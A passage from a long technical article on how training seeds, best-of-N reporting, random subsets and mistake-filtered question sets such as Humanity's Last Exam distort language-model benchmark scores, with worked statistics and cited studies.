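Most of the drop for seed 43 came from logic, where it scored 20.6 points below seed 42. If the overall score weights mathematics, common sense and logic equally, this gap accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the two runs. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements recognised from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two categories. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards answering "unknown" rather than a loss of ability. The seed 43 run also omitted the requested answer line far more often. A training seed can apparently change a response pattern that affects hundreds of answers at once.

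Other measures hardly varied across the three seeds. The reasoning was always entirely in Greek, and its typical length was 132, 148 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that the language result is weak evidence of stability, because a measure at its maximum can't vary upwards. They consider length better evidence because it could have varied in either direction. Length varied slightly more than accuracy in relative terms, but the untrained model typically wrote 1,010 words, so the spread of 20 words was tiny compared with the effect of training. The spread in accuracy was larger than any effect training had on accuracy. The same comparison gives the language result some support, since none of 1,000 reasoning texts from the untrained model were in Greek.

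### Spreads on large and small test sets

Many models vary much less. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. They trained it with five seeds each for their own method, SD-Search, and two rivals. The table compares SD-Search with one of the rivals, AutoRefine. The standard errors come from the spreads across the five seeds.

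| Test set | Questions | AutoRefine (%) | SD-Search (%) | Gain, in points (in standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 62.1 ± 0.6 | 62.4 ± 0.7 | 0.3 (0.7) |
| NQ | 3,610 | 46.4 ± 0.9 | 47.0 ± 1.0 | 0.6 (1.0) |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 44.7 ± 0.8 | 46.7 ± 0.9 | 2.0 (3.7) |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 40.8 ± 1.3 | 42.5 ± 1.2 | 1.7 (2.1) |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | 39.0 ± 1.4 | 42.0 ± 1.5 | 3.0 (3.3) |
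| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 15.8 ± 1.2 | 18.8 ± 1.3 | 3.0 (3.8) |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 40.2 ± 2.6 | 6.3 (3.7) |
| Average of the seven | – | 40.4 ± 0.8 | 42.8 ± 0.8 | 2.4 (4.7) |

The spread is largest on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and Ma and colleagues advise caution about conclusions from any single benchmark. Yet the Bamboogle gain is 3.7 standard errors, because it is large and they trained each method five times. With one run each, the difference would have had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and AutoRefine would have scored higher about 5% of the time. The paper also interprets the average scores of two SD-Search variants, which were only 0.5 and 0.7 points below the full method's. If the researchers trained each variant once, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so these gaps are weak evidence that the full method is better.

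Because a training seed can shift many answers together, more questions reduce only part of the noise from training:

variance across training seeds = τ² + v/n

Here τ is the standard deviation of the shared shift, v is the average variance of the independent changes to each answer, and n is the number of questions. Since v can't exceed p(1 − p), the independent changes produce a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points on the 12,576 questions of 2Wiki. SD-Search varied by 1.5 points there, so nearly all of that variation must come from the shared shift. On Bamboogle, independent changes could produce up to 4.4 points, so they could account for all of the observed 2.6. The Greek study had a large shared shift, since independent changes on 1,000 questions could explain only about a third of its standard deviation.

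How far a training seed shifts scores depends on the model and the training. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that the starting values or the order of the data can swing accuracy by 2 to 4 points when researchers train a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch. Gains of about 2 points at that scale are therefore often noise. But scores can be fairly stable, even on a hard subset. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models by reinforcement learning with three seeds. On the hard part of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation across seeds was at most half a point for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models.

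A method's score can also vary much more on one benchmark than it does overall. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two ways of preparing an image-reading model for reinforcement learning. One method had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over all questions but 3.4 on CharXiv, one of the five benchmarks. The other method scored higher overall with each of three seeds, but if two methods are equally good, one or the other will win all three comparisons a quarter of the time.

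On contest problems, the training seed that scores best can change from one exam to another. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for three training seeds of one method, each averaged over eight answers per problem. The three models scored 46.2%, 51.2% and 50.4% on AIME 2024 and, in the same order, 45.0%, 42.1% and 38.3% on AIME 2026, so the seed with the lowest score on the first exam had the highest on the second. Their averages over four contests were much closer, at 38.1%, 39.2% and 37.1%. Some of the variation comes from randomness in sampling the answers. If single runs have a standard deviation of five points, this randomness alone would give an eight-run average a standard deviation of nearly two points.

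### Earlier searches over hundreds and thousands of seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, varying only the order of the training data and the starting values of the final layer, which held 0.0006% of the parameters. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, their best run scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. RTE has 277 validation questions, so seven points is about 19 answers.

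Scores on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed and did little better than always giving the most common answer. On SST, which has 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Data order and initial weights contributed about equally to the spread.

Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are truly better than others. They compared the best and worst seed for each task and source of randomness, and found a significant difference in all eight cases. But each comparison used the most extreme of the 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds, and only two of the differences remain significant after a standard correction for the number of pairs. A better argument is that one set of starting values ranked in the top three on all four tasks, which would rarely happen by chance.

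Picard (2021) reports the best-known search over seeds in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, which trained a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points, which Picard says many in the field would consider a publishable improvement. Accuracy still ranged from 90.14% to 91.41% across 500 longer training runs. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, the best and worst of 50 seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points for each of three pretrained models.

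Chance alone could explain the best seed's score on CIFAR-10, although Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better. The best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best seed was only 3.5 above it. To show that this seed is intrinsically better, someone would have to test its model on new images.

### Reporting the best of N runs

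The bias from reporting only the best of several runs is easy to calculate. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the chance that all N fall below some value is the chance that one does, raised to the power N. The average of the highest score follows from this. For ten runs it lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 in the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten runs would score about 36%:

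| Runs tried | Expected best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score of R1-Distill-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 36.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 37.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 40.7 |

The first few extra runs cause most of the inflation in the score. Three runs add four points, while going from 20 to 100 runs adds only three more points.

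The bias from reporting the best run cancels if both methods get the same number of tries and their scores vary equally, but often they don't. A paper may compare its own best result with a rival's average or with a single run of the rival. Even with equal numbers of tries, the comparison favours the method whose scores vary more. Open-RS2, whose runs on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, would gain 11.9 points from reporting the best of ten, compared with 7.4 for R1-Distill-1.5B.

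Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much picking the best seed inflates a score, using random forests, whose training depends on the seed, on about 2,000 tabular datasets. The score was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Picking the best seed inflated AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. All five figures are within 0.001 of how far the best of that many draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0104 is expected to exceed the mean. Logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed, showed no inflation.

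In a separate experiment, Roth found that picking the best of ten seeds inflated AUC by 0.137 with 50 rows of data, 0.060 with 500 and 0.007 with 5,000. Roth leaves open whether the sizes carry over to text, but the reason for the pattern does. When scores vary less between seeds, picking the best one inflates the result less.

Researchers can benefit from a lucky seed without choosing it on purpose. Picard points out that they adjust their models many times before publishing, and that each adjustment also changes the randomness, even when it doesn't improve the model. Competing teams add more tries, and reviewers prefer higher scores. So even if a paper reports every run of its final experiment, selection among earlier runs can still inflate its scores.

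Choosing the best run is harmless if its reported score comes from questions that weren't used to choose it. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other training setting, which works when developers have separate validation questions. Someone who picks the best of ten models by their AIME scores and reports those same scores has used the same questions for both selection and evaluation.

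### When the seed picks the questions

The choice of questions creates the same opportunity. Suppose two models get the same score on a benchmark of 500 questions, but each solves 50 that the other fails. A researcher then compares them on 100 of the questions, drawn at random.

If two models each solve 50 questions that the other misses on a 500-question benchmark, their accuracies are equal. On a random subset of 100 questions, however, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points. The calculation counts each question as +1 if only the first model solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. These values have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the average of 100 independent draws would have a variance of 0.2/100 = 0.002. Because the subset is drawn without replacement, this variance is multiplied by (500 − 100)/(500 −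 1), or 0.80, which gives 0.0016. Its square root is 0.040, or 4.0 points.

If the researcher tries 20 subset seeds and keeps the one that most favours the first model, the expected "gain" is 1.87 × 4.0, or about 7.5 points. Running both models many more times on that subset would not expose the problem, because the first model is better on those 100 questions.

Developers do evaluate on such draws. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* that the evaluation code for OpenHands, a popular framework for coding agents, can limit a test to a random subset of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, such as 50 or 200, drawn with the seed 42. For two equally good agents that disagree as often as the models above, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 6.0 points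 on a draw of 50 tasks and 2.5 points on a draw of 200.

Ayyad and colleagues also tested how well small draws of tasks estimate a single agent's success rate. Drawing separately from tasks the agent had previously solved and tasks it had failed cut the typical error by 31% to 51% compared with a plain random draw. But with 5% or 10% of the tasks, the largest error from the best of these simple methods was still as high as 14% on a typical draw and 35% on a bad one.

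Small subsets are least reliable for comparing models of similar strength. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used results from hundreds of models to check how often a small subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They counted a comparison as reliable if the order matched at least 80% of the time. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 51% of comparisons between models with 8 billion parameters were not reliable. Ranking similar models reliably often took about 250 questions. At that size, random draws did about as well as elaborate selection methods, so the number of questions mattered more than how they were chosen.

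### What fixing seed 42 does and does not cure

A researcher who commits to seed 42 before seeing any results can't pick the most favorable of 20 draws, so the expected score difference between two equally good models is zero. A fixed seed also gives everyone who uses the same code and data the same questions, so they can compare models question by question and check the work.

A fixed draw is as lucky or unlucky as any other, and in the example its standard deviation is still 4.0 points. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that, for shortened benchmarks in general, random draws are accurate on average, but developers fix one and reuse it, so the quality of that draw matters. If the 100 questions happen to favour one model by four points, they will do so in every later comparison. Developers who keep each change that raises the score on the same 50 tasks will also gradually select for luck on those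 tasks, whatever the seed.

Fixing the training seed makes a score repeatable but hides how much it varies from seed to seed. Bethard classes using a single fixed seed for replicability as a risky use of seeds, and found risky uses in more than half of 85 computational linguistics papers. In the Greek study, seed 42 gave 76.2%, close to the better of the other two runs. If the researchers had started with seed 43, which gave 68.7%, an alternative that only matched the three-run average of 73.8% would have looked like a gain of five points.

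Readers usually can't tell whether a researcher chose the seed before or after seeing the results. A seed of 42 arouses less suspicion than 3407 because it is a common default, but it could also have been chosen afterward. Even with the seed fixed, a researcher who dislikes the result on 50 tasks can report the result on 200 instead.

### Tuning the subset to favour a model

Selection methods with more settings leave more room for this. *Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes shortening benchmarks by limiting overlap between similar questions. The user chooses four settings: a model that turns each question into a list of numbers, a measure of distance between those lists, a threshold and a selection algorithm. The researchers tested 2,563 combinations across four benchmarks, or about 640 per benchmark.

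Repeating a selection with a different seed almost always gave nearly the same ranking of the 66 language models in the study. Changing the settings could matter much more. In 16% of the combinations of settings, the ranking differed noticeably from that on the full benchmark, with a rank correlation below 0.95. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, one combination had a correlation of 0.82 even though its five seeds agreed closely with one another. Seeds can therefore agree even when the settings were chosen to give a convenient result.

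Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that someone could choose the settings after evaluating models, to produce a subset that favours one of them. They report no case of this, but recommend that benchmark curators fix and publish all the settings before evaluating any model. They also argue that a ranking different from the full benchmark's can be an improvement, because the full benchmark may contain too many questions of one kind. That may be true, but someone who had tried hundreds of settings and kept the most flattering one could use the same argument. Publishing the settings in advance removes that excuse, because curators can correct an imbalance without knowing which model will win.

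## Question sets filtered by a model's mistakes

A selection rule that depends on one model's answers is not neutral, even if it is published in advance. Under the most common rule of this kind, a researcher who needs a hard test set runs a current model on a large benchmark and keeps only the questions it gets wrong. Some of these questions are hard for the model, but others are ones it usually solves and happened to miss.

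### A gain without any improvement

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. A model solves 200 of them 90% of the time, another 200 half the time and the last 100 only 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 58%. A researcher runs the model once and keeps the questions it fails, about 210 in all. The model's score on this subset is 0%, because the researcher removed every question it solved. The researcher then runs the same model on the subset again, with these results on average:

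| Solve rate (%) | Questions in the benchmark | Failed on the first run and kept | Solved on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 20 | 18 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 500 | 210 | 77 |

The unchanged model now scores 77 out of 210, or 36.7%, because of regression to the mean. More than half of the 210 questions are ones the model solves at least half the time. They entered the subset only because of bad luck on the first run, and the score rises because that luck does not repeat.

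The rise would pass any ordinary significance test. Run noise gives the second score a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a rise of 36.7 points is 13 standard deviations. A larger benchmark would not remove the rise. With 50,000 questions in the same proportions, the second score would still be about 36.7%, with a smaller error bar.

The size of the rise follows from the solve rates. Let p be the solve rate of a question and let E[ ] stand for the average over all questions in the original benchmark. The model fails a question with probability 1 − p, which is also the question's chance of entering the subset. If the two runs are independent, the model fails the question and then solves it with probability p(1 − p). Dividing the expected number of questions that the model fails and then solves by the expected number it fails gives the second score:

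expected second score = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

In the example, the false gain is 0.154/0.42, or 0.367. The numerator is the run noise in one answer, taken from the earlier split of the variance, and the denominator is the failure rate. If the model always solved or always failed each question, there would be no run noise and the second score would stay at zero.

Since E[p(1 − p)] equals E[p] × E[1 − p] − Var(p), the same result can take another form:

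expected second score = E[p] − Var(p) / E[1 − p]

If every question had the same solve rate, the variance would be zero and the score would rise back to 58%, because the filter would have selected only questions the model missed by chance.

Running the model several times and keeping only the questions it fails every time reduces the problem. With k runs, the chance of entering the subset becomes (1 − p)ᵏ, and the expected score on the next run is E[p(1 − p)ᵏ]/E[(1 − p)ᵏ]:

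| Failures required | Questions kept | Expected score on the next run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 133 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 78 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 35 | 10.2 |

The score falls towards 10%, the lowest solve rate in the benchmark. Ten failures in a row are good evidence that a question is hard for this model, but they don't show that the model can't solve it. A filter that keeps questions whose measured solve rates fall within a certain range has a milder version of the same problem.

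### Which comparisons the filter distorts

The clearest mistake is to compare a new method with the run that selected the questions. In the example, a new method that solves 40% of the problems its starting model failed has gained 3.3 points, not the 40 a reader would naturally assume, because the starting model would score 36.7% on a second try.

Running the starting model again on the subset removes this error. The new run would average 36.7%, and so would a run of an identical copy, so the expected difference is zero. The difference between two fresh runs is therefore unbiased for these 210 questions, but it may not reflect the change on the full benchmark. Suppose a new training method raises the solve rate on the hardest questions from 10% to 20% but lowers it on the easiest from 90% to 80%. The model's pass@1 on the full benchmark falls from 58% to 56%. Its score on the subset rises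 from 36.7% to 40%, because the subset contains 90 of the 100 hardest questions but only 20 of the 200 easiest.

Fresh runs also fail to make the comparison fair between two equally good models that make different mistakes. Let q be the other model's solve rate on each question. By the same reasoning as before, its expected score on the subset is E[q(1 − p)]/E[1 − p]. If the two models have the same average over the full benchmark, the other model leads on the subset by:

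expected lead = (Var(p) − Cov(p, q)) / E[1 − p]

Cov(p, q) is the covariance, which is high when both models tend to solve the same questions. In the example, Var(p) is 0.0896. If the other model's solve rates have the same variance but are uncorrelated with the filtering model's, it scores its usual 58% on the subset and leads by 21.3 points. Real models tend to fail the same questions, but even a correlation of 0.8 between their solve rates leaves a lead of 4.3 points. When the variances are equal, the lead disappears only if the solve rates match on every question.

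This matters when evaluating new training methods as well as rival companies' models. Retraining a model can change which questions it solves without raising its average accuracy, and the change will look like an improvement on a set built from the old version's failures. To check for this, a researcher can also build a set from the new model's failures and test the old model on it. If the old model leads there by a similar amount, the two models differ in which questions they solve, but neither is better overall.

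Choosing questions that a third model got wrong does not automatically favour either of the models being compared, but it still disadvantages whichever one is more similar to the third model.

### A controlled test with 18 filtering models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects by filtering the same test questions with many different models. They adapted AFLite, an algorithm that other researchers had designed to remove easy examples from datasets. Their version works as follows:

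1. Fine-tune the filtering model on a small part of the task's training data, and use it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 64 random samples of the training examples, and train a simple classifier on each, with those numbers as its only input.
3. Have all 64 classifiers answer every test question, and remove each question that at least 75% of them get right.
4. Remove the most predictable training examples too, up to a fixed number, and return to step 2 with what remains.
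5. Stop when a round removes fewer training examples than that number, or when the training set has shrunk to a preset size.

The classifiers never train on test questions, and 64 of them vote on each question, so one unlucky answer hardly matters. The researchers also trained the models under test separately from the filtering models. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when a test is hard for one particular model, and provides little evidence about bad luck in a single run.

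The 18 models came from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. Each served both as a filter and as a model under test on four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers averaged results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

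Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On the full MNLI test set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the questions left after filtering with DeBERTa-v3-Large, the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The effect was smaller on the two common-sense tests, and most models stayed well above chance. A few of the weakest models scored slightly higher as the filters got stronger, possibly because their mistakes overlapped less with a strong model's.

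The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues give two possible explanations: the filter may be a poor way to build a benchmark, or the remaining questions may be so hard that all models are close to guessing and chance decides their order. After strong filtering, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on these two tests, a narrow range that supports the second explanation. Even if it is correct, the ranking is unreliable, because a small number of answers can move a model several places.

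Almost every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Chance cannot explain this pattern. Models at the very top or bottom of the ranking could move in only one direction, but those in the middle could have moved either way, and they consistently fell. The covariance formula predicts this fall. A separately trained copy of the filtering model shares many of its weaknesses, and the filter collects questions that expose them.

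People also disagreed more about the questions that survived. Five annotators had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets' creators kept a question only if at least three chose the same label. Phang and colleagues report these average rates of agreement:

| Test questions | Agreement on MNLI (%) | Agreement on SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Kept by the weakest filter | 87.2 | 85.8 |
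| Kept by the strongest filter | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Removed by the strongest filter in its first round | 90.6 | 89.6 |

The researchers could not tell whether the contested questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering by a model's mistakes does not separate these cases, because a model that answers a mislabelled question correctly is marked wrong and the question stays in. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several filtering models together might be fairer to individual models, but they expect the contested questions to remain, because every filter they tried favoured such questions to some degree. They propose collecting more annotations for these questions and scoring models on how well they predict the full range of human answers.

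Phang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on datasets in which people write questions to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of one such dataset, ANLI, the writers had to fool RoBERTa-Large. When the researchers trained that model afresh and tested it on those questions, it scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. The researchers draw no firm conclusion because only a few such datasets were available. Phang and colleagues (2022) later added a method that makes questions harder by changing their wording, and again found unstable rankings.

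### Recovering the score on the original questions

A filtered test does not always destroy information about the benchmark it came from. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, show when a researcher can calculate the original score from the filtered one. They divide the questions into levels of difficulty and write the overall score as a weighted sum:

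overall score = sum over all levels of (share of questions at the level × accuracy at the level)

Adding hard questions or removing easy ones changes the share of questions at each difficulty level. Accuracy at each level stays the same if the filtered set contains a fair sample of the original questions at that level. In that case, the researcher can measure accuracy at each level on the filtered set and weight the results by the original shares.

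The worked example meets this condition if the researcher knows the true solve rates and uses them as the levels. Among questions with the same solve rate, only luck on the first run determined which ones entered the subset, so those questions are a fair sample of their level. On the second run, the model solves 90%, 50% and 10% of the questions at the three levels. Weighting these rates by the levels' shares of the original benchmark, which were 40%, 40% and 20%, gives 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 58%, the correct score. Reweighting the first run would give zero, because the model failed every question the researcher kept.

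Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (objects such as vehicles and animals). They defined an image's difficulty as the average error of many existing classifiers and sorted the images into five levels. They built harder datasets by adding difficult images, then trained two types of neural network on them. One was a convolutional network, a design suited to images, and the other was a simpler network. Some of the results, in percent:

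| Images and network | How the researchers chose the hard images | Score on the harder set | Recovered original score | Measured original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, convolutional | Hardest overall | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR10, simple | Hardest overall | 26.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple | Hardest overall | 57.3 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | Same number from each class | 70.5 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
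| Fashion-MNIST, simple | Same number from each class | 65.4 | 78.8 | 75.0 |

When the researchers added the hardest images regardless of class, the recovered score was within 0.8 points of the measured one for all three datasets and both networks. Choosing the same number of hard images from each class increased the error to as much as 3.8 points. Some classes contain more difficult images than others, so after balancing the classes, the images chosen for a level were no longer a fair sample of it.

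Filtering by one model's mistakes usually breaks the condition too, because a question's difficulty for that model can differ from its difficulty for models in general. Suppose models on average solve each of 100 questions half the time, but the filtering model solves 50 of them 90% of the time and the other 50 only 10% of the time. After one run, the filter keeps about 5 questions from the first group and 45 from the second. A fresh run then solves about 9 of those 50 questions, or 18%, although the model's true accuracy at this difficulty level is 50%. Reweighting by general difficulty would carry this error into the recovered score.

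The method also needs questions at every difficulty level, and difficulty estimates from models that were not used to build the test. For this reason, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against difficulty instead of reporting only an average. Readers can then see whether a gain on the hard questions came with a loss on the easy ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent benchmark filtered this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for $500,000 in prizes. *Nature* later published a version as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

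Contributors to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had to test each question on several leading models of the time before submitting it. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model failed. According to the paper's appendix, a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human reviewers and the organisers then reduced these to 2,700 public questions, and corrections after the release brought the number to 2,500.

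Phan and colleagues then ran the filtering models again on the finished exam, together with some models that had played no part in the filter:

| Model | Part of the filter | Score on HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 |

The model o1 solved about 200 questions from a set selected partly using its own earlier failures. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers and to guessing, which amounts to regression to the mean. They kept these questions instead of filtering again, and warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

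Other causes may have contributed. Reviewers helped contributors revise questions after the filter, which could have made some easier. The organisers also graded answers with GPT-4o at submission but with o3-mini in the final test.

The models' settings probably affected the size of the rise. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so random guessing on these alone would score up to 4.8 points. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. In the final test, the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and a model at temperature zero tends to repeat its answers, including wrong guesses. They could not do this for o1, which runs only at temperature 1. If the submission check used the same settings, o1 had a better chance than the others of correctly answering a question it had failed earlier, so its higher score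 may reflect both greater ability and more regression.

Small gaps between the early models are hard to interpret for the same reason. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%. The filter used o1 but not DeepSeek-R1, and the 0.7-point gap is also less than one standard error on about 2,150 questions. Run noise and the choice of questions can't explain o3-mini's much higher score of 13.4%, but some of its lead over o1 may come from the use of o1 in the filter.

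Later progress on HLE was far larger than the filter could have produced. The right starting point for measuring it is the 8.0% that o1 scored in the final test, not the near-zero score implied by the filter. The best model on Scale AI's leaderboard in August 2025 scored 25.3%. By 1 May 2026, according to the Scale AI figures in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 46.4%, a gain of 38 points over o1, while GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 44.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 36.2%. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so progress on this leaderboard was somewhat slower than that.

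Regression to the mean cannot explain those 38 points, because both scores come from runs after the questions were selected. Training on leaked questions could explain some of the 38 points, because the exam has been public since 2025. The organisers hold back a private set of questions to check for this, but Scale AI's leaderboard page lists no scores on that set.

Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For two models near 45%, this requires a gap of about 3.9 points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro would share a rank. The usual significance test would require only about 2.8 points. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not any bias from the filter. Four of the six models used for filtering came from OpenAI. If OpenAI's newer models still share some of those models' weaknesses, HLE is slightly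 harder for them than for rival models. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this bias, but it could easily matter when comparing models two points apart.

Phan and colleagues estimate from an audit of 200 questions that experts also disagree with 15.4% of the answers in HLE's public set, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. They consider this much disagreement normal for difficult expert material and point out that a single reviewer can miss an obscure source that settles the answer. Counting every objection by a single reviewer raised the rate in the biology, chemistry and health sample from 18% to 25%.

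Reweighting cannot turn an HLE score into a score on a broader, unfiltered exam. It would need the submissions that models solved, and even those did not represent academic questions in general, because contributors were trying from the start to write questions the models would get wrong.

### What the filter gains

Despite these problems, filtering by mistakes can restore room for improvement when a benchmark is saturated. When work on HLE began, leading models already scored more than 90% on MMLU, an older test that covers dozens of subjects.

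Suppose that, in the worked example, a new model solves the hardest questions 20% of the time instead of 10% and is otherwise unchanged. On the full benchmark, this raises its score by 2.0 points. The difference between single runs of the two models has a standard error of 2.5 points from run noise, so the gain is 0.8 standard errors. On the 210 filtered questions, the gain is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.2, or about 1.0 standard errors. The subset is therefore slightly more sensitive with fewer than half the questions. If the researcher repeats the runs on the subset until both tests use the same number of answers, the gain there reaches 1.6 standard errors, twice the figure for the full benchmark. This advantage depends on running both models afresh and on the improvement being in the hard questions.

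Bowman, who worked with Phang on the AFLite study, rejects such filters for benchmarks altogether. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, slides for a talk, Bowman argues that making a test harder does not make it more representative of the skill it should measure. The filtering model scores zero by design and similar models score low, whatever their ability. A person tested only on questions chosen because they fail them would also score zero, however well they knew the language. Bowman also worries that people will mistake these low scores for a fair measure of ability and underestimate current systems. The artificially low scores make the next model's progress look larger than it is.

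Results on HLE partly support Bowman's argument. As he predicts, the low scores in 2025 of the models used to filter the questions were poor evidence of how much those models knew. But newer models' scores on HLE have since differed by tens of points, whereas all 18 models tested on the most strongly filtered version of MNLI scored within about ten points of each other. One likely reason is that HLE's contributors wrote new, difficult questions, which experts reviewed after the filtering, while AFLite could only remove questions from an existing test and left in those with the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues are less critical than Bowman and consider filtered tests workable, but they advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the scores of the models used to filter it.

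Bowman instead proposes deciding which skills matter, collecting representative examples and checking them carefully, even if the resulting test is small. This removes the bias towards or against particular models, but takes more work and gives larger standard errors. Bowman still thinks model failures can help identify what a new test should cover.

The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists HLE as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses HLE-Diamond instead, a set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on HLE-Diamond to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company runs each model once on the 1,000 questions, and the standard error of a score can be as high as 1.6 points. For physics, it uses a "hard subset"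 of 40 of the 70 problems in the CritPt v2 benchmark, with five attempts at each. Anyone who selects such a subset based on which problems current models fail needs to rerun those models on it before using their scores as a baseline.

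## Question sets filtered by human reviewers: SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond

Human reviewers can also filter a test's questions by removing those with unclear wording or a faulty answer key. Their verdicts don't depend on any model's answers, so this filter doesn't handicap particular models the way a filter by model mistakes does. SWE-bench Verified, for software repair, and GPQA Diamond, for science, are two of the most widely reported tests of recent years, and both came out of such reviews. The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified missed many faulty tasks, which later turned up among the tasks that models kept failing. The review behind GPQA Diamond inflated the human expert score that people compare models with.

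### How a program grades a SWE-bench task

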